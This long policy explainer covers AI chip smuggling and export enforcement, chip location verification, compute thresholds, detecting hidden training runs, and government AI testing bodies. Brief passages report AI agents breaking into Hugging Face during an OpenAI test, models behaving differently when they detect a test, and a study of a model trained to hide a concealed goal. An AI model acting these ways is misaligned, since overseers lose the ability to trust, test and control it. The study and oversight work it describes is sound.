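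Megaspeed is a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centers, including to Chinese customers. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips since 2023, while Nvidia had counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 or so may have gone to China, but they could also have been in storage or on their way to a data center. Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that Megaspeed smuggled none.

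The Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies to its Entity List on November 23, which restricts what suppliers may send them. The department can do this without proving a crime in court. The Justice Department is still investigating. Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3 that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, but Nvidia had found no proof against Megaspeed, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). He said Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed after Nvidia could not carry out some inspections. The sales stopped in the summer of 2025, although Huang had known of a federal investigation since 2024, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'I need to be more careful'* (2026).

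The better-established cases are much smaller. One case, which involved 1,776 H100s and a company called Hao Global, ended in a plea deal. In October 2026, police arrested the owner of Earthmade Computer, another California server business, over an alleged $300 million of shipments with false paperwork about the final buyer. Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues (2026) point out in *5G CATS* that investigators in such cases work from shipping and payment records, months or years after the chips are gone.

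### How the Nvidia affair changed the politics

On October 29, The New York Times reported that US intelligence officials believed Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive close to Jensen Huang, was a Chinese intelligence asset. Lau and colleagues recount that Jensen Huang admitted to an affair with her, resigned on November 12 and returned 11 days later after Trump pressed Nvidia's board. He says he does not believe she was a spy, and Beijing calls the allegation unfounded. The Commerce Department released its rule on rented chips four days after he resigned, but the rule is 132 pages long, so officials had probably been working on it for some time. Congress had also been considering the chip bills for months. The scandal mainly made those bills harder to oppose and drew attention to the Commerce Department's conduct. Its agents had investigated Megaspeed for months before Nvidia's lawyers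 contacted them, and the case then went to the Justice Department. A spokesman said the Commerce Department had followed proper procedure. The Senate committee has authorized a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick if he does not appear on December 17 (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

### Why Chinese companies turned to renting

For a Chinese company that could not buy the best chips, renting them abroad was usually better than smuggling. Renting was apparently legal, it did not require the company to build a data center, and it avoided black-market prices. One order in Epoch AI's records was worth $50 million at the manufacturer's price and $103 million on resale. Another went from $180 million to $230 million.

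Data center owners had a similar reason to prefer renting. The National Law Review suggests they had little reason to divert chips into China when they could sell Chinese customers the computing power, apparently without breaking the law. This fits ChinaTalk's estimates, in which rented computing power is more than twice the smuggled amount.

*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that customers could rent about 9 million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 through 2025. If ChinaTalk is right, Chinese companies were using about 1 million of those 9 million. Enforcing the November rule on rented chips therefore means finding a minority of customers in a very large market.

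The Commerce Department has tried to make foreign governments help enforce the controls. Mint reports that the department threatened import restrictions and stricter chip licensing for countries that tolerate evasion. Malaysia and Singapore would have much to lose from either measure.

But if the rule on renting works, some of the demand may return to smuggling. In April 2025, the US government restricted Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip designed for China. Smugglers then moved more than $1 billion of AI chips into the country in about three months, according to the Financial Times. Some of that trade would have happened anyway, because Nvidia's much better Blackwell chips were becoming available.

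### What BIS can enforce

BIS's 2025 budget was $191 million for all its work, which covers far more than AI chips. The Trump administration requested $313 million for fiscal 2026 and $450 million for fiscal 2027. CNAS estimated that smugglers had made about $140 million in profit from three reported cases, while BIS had about $55 million a year for enforcement. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, think BIS would be short of resources even with $450 million, and say its technology is out of date.

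Inspectors do not need to check every chip to discover a large diversion. If a fraction *f* of a customer's chips is missing and an inspector asks to see *n* of them, chosen at random, then

chance of finding at least one missing = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*.

If the gap in Megaspeed's records were real, about 37 percent of the chips would be missing, and an inspector who asked to see ten chips would detect the gap 99 percent of the time. If only 1 percent were missing, the inspector would need to ask for about 300 to have a 95 percent chance of detecting it.

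It is harder for inspectors to get into a site with a reliable list of the chips that should be there. Avellar and Grunewald explain that BIS's records show how many chips a company has received over time, but not which ones should be at a given site now. Inspectors can also be fooled. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that the defendants put manufacturer labels and serial numbers on dummy servers that stood in for real ones already sent to China.

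Avellar and Grunewald suggest asking a customer at short notice to send back particular chips, which the customer could not do with a dummy server. They would also let private auditors do much of the checking, because BIS has too few staff. CSIS's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* proposes certifying distributors and requiring the use of approved shipping companies. CNAS wants whistleblowers to receive a share of the fines.

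The law also limits whom BIS can punish. Nvidia is not responsible for a reseller diverting its chips unless Nvidia knew of the diversion or ignored warning signs. Huang told senators that chips leaked "from our customers' customers' customer". American law covers the foreign reseller, but putting that person on trial usually requires another government to arrest and extradite them.

Enforcement also depends on which buyers the Commerce Department approves. Lau and colleagues report that by May 11, 2026, the department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, according to licensing records released by a House committee chairman. None had shipped by then. Together, the approved chips have more computing power than Epoch AI thinks smugglers had delivered by the end of 2025. The buyers included Tencent and Alibaba, which are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military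 companies.

### How a chip can show where it is

Location verification would let BIS or a chipmaker check where chips are without visiting them. The usual proposal relies on how long a message takes to travel.

1. The manufacturer stores a secret digital key inside each chip and keeps a matching public key, which can confirm the chip's signature but cannot produce it.
2. A server at a known location sends the chip a new random number and starts a timer. The server signs the message so that the chip can check where it came from.
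3. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back. Nobody could have prepared the reply in advance, because the number is new each time.
4. The server checks the signature and stops the timer. Signals in optical fiber cover about 200 km per millisecond, so

   maximum distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2.

5. Other servers repeat the test. The chip has to be somewhere within range of all of them.

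If a server in Singapore gets a chip's reply in 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 km away. Mainland China is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore, so the chip cannot be on the mainland. A cautious verifier would assume the signal travels at the speed of light, 300 km per millisecond, in case part of the route is by radio. That raises the limit to 1,500 km, which still rules out the mainland. The test is much harder to pass near China. Taiwan is about 130 km from the mainland at its nearest point, and a server there would need a reply within 1.3 milliseconds.

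A slow reply does not prove that a chip has moved. A reply that takes 30 milliseconds could come from a chip 3,000 km away or from one next door on a congested network. A chip that does not reply may be broken, in a warehouse or in China. BIS would have to investigate these cases, so the main benefit would be to clear most chips quickly and leave inspectors with fewer to check.

The test also works only if nobody has extracted the secret key and put it in another device. It shows where a chip is, but TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that this is not enough to establish who is using it. A chip in Malaysia could therefore pass every test while a prohibited customer uses it.

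Rajaraman and colleagues studied how to make the timing more precise. Delays in software and network equipment make ordinary reply times vary, so the verifier has to allow for the slowest honest replies. They calculate that each millisecond of allowance lets a cheat hide a chip about 100 km farther away. They propose putting a 5G radio in the same package as the chip and connecting it to a nearby base station run by a phone company. In a computer simulation, this reduced the variation to 2.6 milliseconds, and the verifier caught every attempt to relay the signal from 300 km away. But they simulated only one device on an otherwise idle network, and nobody has yet built the chip.

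The design would also stop a chip from computing if it failed a check. Each successful check would let the chip run for a limited time, and a stopped chip would resume once it passed again. About one honest reply in 1,000 would arrive too late, so the verifier would flag a chip for investigation only after nine failures in 1,000 checks. If failures are independent, an honest chip has about a one in a million chance of failing that often.

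Nvidia's existing tool, Fleet Intelligence, is less ambitious. Data center operators install a program that reports to Nvidia on their chips. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the tool also uses communication delays to assess location. It can cryptographically confirm the identity of Blackwell and newer chips. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from CSET, a Georgetown University research center, that such location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to tell whether a chip is in Singapore or Shenzhen, but not always whether it is in Singapore or in a Malaysian data center just across the border.

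On November 30, three days before Huang's Senate hearing, Nvidia said it would require the tool at non-U.S. neoclouds, companies that specialize in renting out AI chips. It gave no start date. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia disclosed no penalties for refusing but plans to inspect chips in person after delivery. The tool covered more than 100,000 chips, less than 2 percent of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2026.

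### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would make some form of checking compulsory. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March. Within a year of the bill becoming law, the Commerce Secretary would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips sent abroad or transferred there. The mechanism would have to allow, as far as practicable with existing methods, "reliable verification" of whether someone had illegally diverted the chip.

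Commerce could choose a location test like the one above, or accept periodic inspections or a company's own statement about where its chips are. A weak method could leave enforcement much as it is now. Rehman, who says she has no legal expertise, objects that the text does not require inspections to be random. If a company knows when inspectors are coming, it can prepare. She also thinks a year is too long to wait.

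On December 4 the bill was still waiting for a final vote on the defense package. Eastland describes the latest version as requiring either location tracking or inventory monitoring. If Trump signed the bill in December 2026, the requirement could start as late as December 2027. It would not affect chips already smuggled to China.

### Untested, insecure and bad for trust

The Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, calls the bill's requirements untested and possibly infeasible. But Representative Bill Foster, a former physicist and Democratic cosponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's staff told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this" (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). They never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. The company has since announced that it will require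 a tracking tool, however, so it is hard to argue that all chip tracking is infeasible.

It is reasonable to call the technology untested against people trying to cheat. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that an operator can disable or remove a reporting program that runs on its own servers. Nvidia could treat a missing report as a reason to inspect, but it has not published any trial showing how often Fleet Intelligence detects a chip that has moved, and the number of chips covered does not measure this.

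The security objection is that any feature that lets an outsider control a chip could also let a hacker control it. This is a serious problem for designs that can disable a chip, since one stolen key might shut down a hospital's computers, but much less serious for a chip that only signs a random number. The bill does not require a remote off switch, and Commerce could satisfy it without changing the chips. Fleet Intelligence only reads data from the servers, and customers can examine its open-source code.

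Even a harmless feature can make customers suspicious. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over possible "backdoors" in the H20, citing American proposals to track chips. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors or kill switches. Supporters of strict controls may not mind losing Chinese customers, but buyers in Southeast Asia or the Gulf could have the same worry, and some might choose Huawei. CNAS would offer buyers an incentive by making proof of location a condition of receiving an export license, and honest buyers might accept a little monitoring if it meant getting the chips sooner.

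### How to tell whether enforcement is working

Arrests are a poor measure of whether enforcement is working, because they rise both when smuggling increases and when investigators get better at finding it. Black-market prices are more informative. If enforcement is making chips harder to obtain, the markup in China should rise while the number of sellers falls. A higher markup alone could mean that Chinese companies want more chips.

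BIS could get a more direct answer by choosing exported chips at random every year, trying to locate each one, and publishing the share it could not find. If it failed to find 50 out of 1,000 chips, the true missing share would probably be between about 4 and 7 percent, a far narrower range than any current estimate of smuggling. The sample would have to come from manufacturers' records, since a list from data centers would leave out the chips that never arrived.

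How quickly missing chips are noticed also matters. Location checks should cut this time from months or years to days, at least for chips that a customer has installed. Chips that vanish during shipping would take longer to notice, unless buyers had to register them by a fixed date. Malaysian and Chinese customs figures for 2027 will provide another test. If the gap between the two countries' records of their server trade closes, and no similar gap opens between China and another country, smugglers have probably lost a route rather than switched to a new one.

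## Can training compute show which runs need oversight?

A location check can show where a chip is but not what it is computing. To supervise frontier models, a government also has to know which training runs need oversight, preferably before they finish. Most laws and bills rely on a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies. The European Union uses 10^25 operations, while California and New York use 10^26.

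### Estimating the size of a run

A developer can estimate training compute from the model's design, as 6 × parameters × tokens, or from the hardware:

training compute = chips × top speed × utilization × time.

Utilization is the share of their top speed that the chips reach in practice, since they spend part of the time waiting for data. An H100 can perform 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, a common format for training. At 40 percent utilization for 90 days, one chip performs

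989 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 7.776 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 3.08 × 10^21 operations.

A 90-day run of 10^26 operations therefore takes about 32,500 H100s. The table also covers the faster B200 and a run of 10^24 operations, the limit in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty. The power figures assume 1.4 kilowatts for each H100 and 2 kilowatts for each B200, including a share of the power used by servers, networking and cooling.

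| Training compute | H100s for 90 days | Power | B200s for 90 days | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 32,500 | 45 MW | 14,300 | 29 MW |
| 10^25 | 3,250 | 4.5 MW | 1,430 | 2.9 MW |
| 10^24 | 325 | 0.45 MW | 143 | 0.29 MW |

An average American home uses about 1.2 kilowatts, so the largest run draws as much power as nearly 40,000 homes. The November 2026 export rule lets a Chinese company rent up to 757 H100s, and that many would need about 386 days to reach 10^25 operations. Training on 8-bit numbers, which the chip processes twice as fast, could cut that to just over six months.

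Meta published enough about Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from 2024, to compare the two methods. Meta trained the largest version, which has 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations. Meta also reported 30.84 million H100-hours. At 40 percent utilization, that gives 4.4 × 10^25 operations, 16 percent more than the first estimate, so the chips probably averaged about 35 percent utilization. European rules accept either method if the estimate is accurate to within 30 percent, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). A developer that honestly estimates 9 × 10^24 operations could therefore be above the EU threshold.

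Deciding which computation to count is harder than adding it up. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) say developers should generally count all computation that contributes to a model's abilities. If a company privately generates 100 examples and trains on the best 10, it should count the computation used to generate all 100. It can leave out safety tests and experiments that only taught its staff something.

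Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) raises the related question of whether a small model's total should include the computation used to train a large model that wrote its training data. Including it can make the total much larger. For example, a model with 500 billion parameters that took 10^26 operations to train can write 100 billion tokens of training data with about 10^23 operations, a thousandth as many.

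### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, make the best-known case for these thresholds, but they call training compute a "very crude proxy for risk". More compute usually makes a model better at predicting text, which usually makes it more capable, and a more capable model can usually do more harm. None of these links is perfect. If each had a correlation of 0.8, and nothing else connected compute to risk, the correlation between compute and risk would be 0.8^3, or about 0.5.

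They still prefer compute as a first filter because a developer can calculate it before training begins. With a given training method, a developer can't reduce compute without making the model worse, but might be able to lower a benchmark score while leaving the model just as dangerous. A cloud company could also confirm how much compute a customer used without seeing the customer's code or data.

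Large runs are expensive, so a high threshold spares universities and most startups. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10^26 operations cost about $70 million. At their assumed rental price of $1.80 an hour for an H100, the chip-hours in the table would cost about $126 million, but few small developers could afford either amount.

In their scheme, crossing the threshold leads to notification, testing and a few precautions such as better security. The test results determine what else the developer has to do. Missing a dangerous model because it falls below the threshold is a more serious mistake than including a harmless one, since nobody examines the dangerous model, while the harmless model's developer loses some time and money.

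Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, expects more of these mistakes as small models improve. Falcon 180B, for example, performed worse than Llama-3 8B, which has less than a twentieth as many parameters. The difference in compute is smaller because Meta trained Llama-3 8B on about four times as much text, but by the formula above, Falcon still used about five times as many operations. The example shows that better data and methods can outweigh a fivefold difference in compute, though a developer with equally good methods could still gain from using more.

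Hooker also complains that no government had justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26. President Biden's 2023 executive order set a lower threshold, 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological data. One such model exceeded it sixfold but did not seem clearly more dangerous than earlier ones. A developer could also avoid the lower threshold by keeping biological data below half of the training data.

She would replace fixed thresholds with one that moves each year to cover a set percentage of new models, and combine compute with other measures in a risk index. A moving threshold would help regulators keep up, but a developer could not know before training where its model would rank among that year's releases. The regulator would also examine the same share of models regardless of how many were dangerous.

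A fixed threshold covers more models every year as computing gets cheaper. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts, as its median estimate, that 165 models will exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028 and 81 will exceed 10^26. This growth gives regulators a reason to raise the threshold, but better training methods give them a reason to lower it, because developers can reach the same ability with fewer operations. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends that regulators be able to change the threshold quickly, as the European Commission can without a vote of the full European Parliament on a new law.

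### What changed after 2024

Heim and Koessler recommended counting only the compute used in the main training run. Further training usually added about 1 percent to the total, and 14 percent in the largest case they knew of, apart from a small robotics model. Their recommendation was reasonable in May 2024, but developers soon began to use much more compute for reinforcement learning.

According to Epoch AI, developers found new ways to train "reasoning models" around September 2024. These methods let them match a model's performance with roughly a tenth as much initial training. OpenAI applied them to a smaller model, and GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, even though it did better at coding and search. Epoch AI estimated both totals because OpenAI does not publish them.

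GPT-5 supports Hooker's argument, because the better model probably used less training compute. Epoch AI also estimates that other leading models of the time, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, used less than three times as much compute as GPT-4, which it usually puts at about 2 × 10^25 operations. These leading models were therefore probably under the 10^26 threshold in American laws and bills but over the European threshold, so a lower threshold would have worked as the first filter that Heim and Koessler want.

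Epoch AI expected total training compute to start rising again because reinforcement learning was growing quickly. It cited an estimate that developers could increase the compute for this stage tenfold every four months. A stage that began at 1 percent of the compute used for initial training would match it after eight months, and further growth would need a larger total budget. Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. There are no public compute estimates for the leading closed models of 2026, including GPT-6, so outsiders can't check the prediction or tell which of these models exceed 10^26 operations.

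### Computing power used after training

A finished model can often solve harder problems if it writes out a longer chain of reasoning or makes many attempts and keeps the best. The cost is roughly

inference compute = 2 × parameters × tokens.

A model with 500 billion parameters uses about 10^12 operations per token. If its agents read and write a billion tokens while working on one problem, they use 10^21 operations, which 1,000 H100s could perform in about 40 minutes. This is inference compute, so it doesn't count toward a training threshold. OpenAI's agents also relied on inference compute when they broke into Hugging Face, since OpenAI was testing them. A regulator could have learned from a training threshold that the models deserved attention, but not that OpenAI was running a dangerous test.

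*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that enough inference compute could make a model below the threshold as powerful as one above it. It adds that this effect is limited, mainly because many methods stop helping after a certain point. A model of GPT-4's ability might gain little from most of a 100,000-fold increase in inference compute. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, suggests that extra inference might let a developer achieve with 10^24 training operations what would otherwise take 10^26. These figures are illustrative, not measured, but they show how far below the threshold a regulator might have to look.

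One possible fix is to cover all models above 10^26 operations, and those above about 10^24 that have been further trained to make good use of extra inference. Regulators would then have to judge which further training has that effect. The lower threshold would also cover far more developers.

A threshold on inference compute would be hard to design. If customers of the 500-billion-parameter model used a trillion tokens a day, the total would reach 10^26 operations in 100 days, but this would mainly reflect the model's popularity. A per-task limit would be easier to evade. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) points out that several parties can split the work, or one agent can reuse results that another agent stored. Some agents also keep learning while they work, so it is unclear whether their computation is training or inference.

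The Hawley-Blumenthal bill in the U.S. Congress is unclear about whether its threshold counts the computing power used to deploy and run a model. Its definition of "computing power" includes those resources, but the threshold applies to the computing power with which a system "was trained".

### Thresholds on ability, revenue or the whole company

Tests of a model's abilities are a better guide to danger than training compute, but they are expensive and can't be run before the model exists. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* adds that tests for dangerous abilities do not address unknown ways a model could fail. Test results are therefore more useful for deciding what a developer must do after testing than for deciding which developers' models to test.

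Another option is effective compute, which adjusts the number of operations for improvements in training methods. If training became three times as efficient each year, a run of 10^25 operations would count as 9 × 10^25 two years later. Heim and Koessler think this would track risk better but would be much harder to measure. A regulator would need to know how efficient each company's secret training methods were.

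Revenue is easy to check, and a revenue threshold exempts small firms, but a developer's sales don't show how dangerous its AI is. Safe Superintelligence, which former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without selling a product. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer like this could spend billions on AI and still avoid the yearly audit because its revenue would be too low.

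A threshold on a company's total AI research spending would cover such a developer, as well as work outside the final training run. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that OpenAI used most of its computing power in 2024 for experiments, not for final training runs or serving customers. Epoch AI's estimates imply that training GPT-4.5 cost less than a tenth of the roughly $5 billion OpenAI spent on computing for research and development that year.

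It makes sense to apply rules on security, whistleblowers and internal use to whole companies. This approach is less useful for deciding which of a company's models to test, and a company could avoid the rules by moving its research into affiliates unless the law counted them together. A company's total spending also includes projects unrelated to frontier models. A regulator could use total spending to decide which companies to supervise, then use training compute to decide which of their models to examine first. It would still need another way to find dangerous models from small companies.

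*AI Agents Should be Regulated* would instead base the rules for agents on how autonomously they operate. This would address the behavior that worried people after the July break-in, but a regulator could measure agents' autonomy only once they were running.

### Looking for a run that nobody declared

Compute thresholds mostly depend on developers reporting their own training runs. The 2023 executive order introduced the first compute threshold in force, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*. It required developers to tell the government about planned and ongoing runs above 10^26 operations, until Trump revoked it in January 2025. The European Union still requires developers to give notice within two weeks of reaching 10^25 operations. A developer could try to avoid oversight by not reporting a run, so regulators need some way to check.

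Manufacturers know what they sold and BIS knows what it licensed for export, but nobody has a complete, current list of who holds which chips. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) supports a proposal that chip producers and sellers report every transfer. A register built from these reports would have to be very accurate. ChinaTalk puts the world's stock at about 20 million H100-equivalents. If 1 percent were missing from the register, the missing chips would be enough for six simultaneous 90-day training runs of 10^26 operations each.

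Cloud companies already record which customers use which chips and for how long. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that this information covers the main signs a regulator would need. The paper also discusses requiring providers to check who owns a customer and what the customer wants the computing power for. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), BIS now expects exporters to keep records of the checks that foreign data centers make. However, BIS wants to identify Chinese customers rather than large training runs. A developer could also split its work among several providers, and a company that owns its data centers has no provider to report it.

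Utility meters already record electricity use, and infrared images can reveal the heat from an undeclared data center. Large training runs draw a lot of power for weeks, but so do climate simulations and other scientific computing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no published study of how often a power-based test would misclassify these workloads as training.

That error rate matters because most data centers would have no hidden run. Suppose five of 1,000 large sites have one, and a test detects 95 percent of hidden runs but also flags 5 percent of the other sites. It would flag about 55 sites, only about five of them correctly. Inspectors could visit all 55, but a government could not fairly punish a company on the test alone. The test would also work poorly at very large sites. A 45-megawatt run would be less than a tenth of the load at a 500-megawatt data center, and the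 treaty draft's limit of 10^24 operations corresponds to less than half a megawatt.

An inspector can count chips and ask what each group of them has been doing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls this "compute accounting". The operator only has to explain enough of the chips' time to show that the rest was too little for a large run. A site with 100,000 H100s has 216 million chip-hours in 90 days, and a run of 10^26 operations needs about 70 million of them. The operator therefore has to account for at least 68 percent of the time to rule out a run of that size, and 97 percent to rule out a run of 10^25. Inspectors would also need to add up the unexplained time across sites and over longer periods.

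Inside one country, a legislature could give inspectors the right to enter data centers and examine these records. A hidden run at a large company would also involve many employees who might report it. Detecting hidden runs domestically therefore depends at least as much on legal powers and whistleblower protections as on new technology.

### Checking between rival states

Rival governments can't rely on each other's police or courts. *International Agreements on AI Safety* points to the chemical weapons treaty, which lets a member that suspects a violation ask the treaty's inspectorate for a challenge inspection. By 2024, more than 25 years after the treaty took effect, no member had asked for one, and a right to inspect is worth less if governments are reluctant to use it.

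In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that the chips store evidence of the computations they ran.

1. From time to time, each chip stores a short digital fingerprint of the model weights in its memory.
2. The developer keeps the training data, the settings and regular checkpoints of the model.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random and read their stored fingerprints.
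4. The developer shows which declared run each fingerprint came from. Inspectors then repeat a small part of that run to check that it really leads from one checkpoint to the next.

The sampling formula for missing chips also applies to undeclared runs. If an undeclared run used 32,500 chips out of a million, a random sample of 100 would include at least one of them 96 percent of the time. For a run of 10^25 operations on 3,250 chips, inspectors would need to sample about 920 chips for a 95 percent chance of including at least one from the run.

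Repeating part of a run also takes a lot of computing power. One percent of a 10^26-operation run would keep 325 H100s busy for 90 days. The result will not match exactly because chips round numbers slightly differently, so inspectors have to allow some error, but not enough to hide cheating. Both governments would also have to trust the data center that repeats the work with the developer's weights and data.

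*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests preventing some chips from taking part in a large training run by dividing them into small groups with slow outside connections. During ordinary training, the groups have to exchange corrections to the model's parameters after every batch of text. For a model with 500 billion parameters, each exchange is about a terabyte at 16 bits per parameter. At one gigabyte a second, that takes 1,000 seconds, and the two million exchanges in a typical run of 10^26 operations would take about 65 years. The chips could still answer customers' questions, because text takes up very little space.

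Better training methods could weaken this restriction. In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers described a method called DiLoCo that needs 500 times less communication. In the example above, DiLoCo would cut the time for exchanges from 65 years to about seven weeks. The researchers tested it on models far smaller than a frontier model, so it might not work as well at this scale. But inspectors would have to keep tightening the limit as such methods improved.

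Hardware-enabled guarantees, known as FlexHEG, would put a secure monitoring device next to each chip to check whether the chip was part of a large training run. Like Shavit's logs, this is still a design.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes six layers of checking, including chip features, separate monitoring devices and whistleblowers, so that anyone cheating would have to defeat several at once. The study covers work that uses thousands of advanced chips for several months. A run of 10^25 operations is just large enough to fall within that range. The draft treaty's limit of 10^24 is a tenth of that, so a government could not assume that the same checks would enforce it.

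Monitoring finished models is easier to start but no easier to secure against a state. Ansari rated 20 ways to monitor or control inference and found that companies already use the technology behind 15 of them, but he judged none adequate if a capable government was running the model and wanted to cheat. The ratings are mostly his own judgment, though a second person rated seven of the methods and gave five of them the same rating.

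### What a field trial would have to show

In a convincing trial, one team would hide training runs in a working data center, and a team of inspectors would try to find them without knowing when or where they took place. The hiding team should pause its runs, mix them with customers' work and divide them between sites, as a real cheat would. If the inspectors found all of 59 hidden runs, they could be 95 percent confident that their method detects at least 95 percent of runs hidden in those ways. Full runs would be too expensive, but much of the trial could use a few hours of training on a thousand chips.

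The trial would also have to include many legitimate workloads, such as scientific simulations and ordinary inference, to measure false alarms. Speed matters because training continues while inspectors investigate. If they discover a 90-day run of 10^26 operations after 30 days, the developer already has a model trained with about 3.3 × 10^25 operations, more than three times the European threshold.

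Data center operators would want to know how much the monitoring slows their chips and whether inspectors could learn trade secrets from it. A treaty would need a harder trial in which the hiding team controls the building, the power supply and the network, and has months to tamper with the instruments.

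## Can a licensing agency judge well and stay independent?

An agency that finds a large training run still has to decide whether to let it continue. Critics of licensing doubt that it could make this decision well, because governments employ few people who understand frontier models. They also expect AI companies or politicians to influence the decision.

### What an official would need to know

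To justify refusing a training run, an official would have to know roughly what the finished model could do, whether the developer's precautions would contain it, and what people would lose if nobody built it. Tests during the run provide better evidence than extrapolating from older models, but they are better at showing that a model is dangerous than that it is safe. A model that fails to break into a well-defended network may have lacked the right software tools, or the test may have been faulty. IFP points out that evaluators have to try different setups and read hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to tell whether it really lacks the ability.

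A long series of clean tests also can't rule out rare failures. After *n* independent tests without a failure, an evaluator can be 95 percent confident only that the failure rate is below about 3 ÷ *n*. After 3,000 clean tests, the rate could still be 0.1 percent, which would mean 1,000 failures a day if customers gave the model a million tasks a day. The calculation also assumes that the model acts the same way outside the test, but some models behave differently when they detect a test.

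Evaluators do better when they have more access to a model. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send the model questions, failed. The test used one model with a planted flaw, and the teams knew there was something to find, so a real case would be harder.

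Licensing also requires an agreed standard for applicants to meet. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2023), Neel Guha, Christie Lawrence and colleagues argued that no such standard existed, that the federal government lacked the staff to apply one, and that licensing could strengthen the largest companies. They also warned that a single agency could not maximize safety, privacy, fairness and accuracy at once because these goals conflict. They saw more promise in measures such as incident reporting, which would let the government learn about the risks first.

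In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who studies drug regulation, and Carson Ezell agreed that drug-style approval fits AI badly for now, because the product is hard to define and nobody can put reliable probabilities on the harms. But they thought better tests and experience with milder rules could solve some of these problems. Both papers are about whether to create a licensing system. An official who already had the power to license could not wait for better tests, because letting a run go ahead is also a decision.

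### The testers governments have now

Three public bodies do the work closest to what a licensing agency would need. None of them approves training runs.

| Body | Money | Staff | Access to models | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | $10 million a year, plus a $10 million loan spread over two years | Less than a third of AISI's | Voluntary agreements | None |
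| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | £66 million a year | More than 100 technical staff, plus others | Voluntary agreements | None |
| EU AI Office | Part of the European Commission's budget | More than 140, including over 40 in its AI safety unit | Legally binding requests for information, and its own evaluations | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |

CAISI recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the center has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its research. At IFP's estimate of $350,000 a year per technical employee, $10 million would pay for fewer than 30 people and leave nothing for computing power. IFP estimates that CAISI needs $26 million a year for a minimal version of its duties and $84 million for all of them. The administration asked for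 $27 million for fiscal 2027. Representative Jay Obernolte thinks CAISI needs closer to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, although his own bill provides $20 million.

Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on its Mythos and Fable models list several weaknesses found by the British institute, AISI, and none found by CAISI, though CAISI may have reported some privately. In October the British government promised AISI another £120 million, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

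But AISI can test a model only if the developer lets it. AISI wrote in September that no organization outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. The White House had also reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until an American review was complete. According to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, a minister later said that AISI was testing the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He would not promise that the access was permanent.

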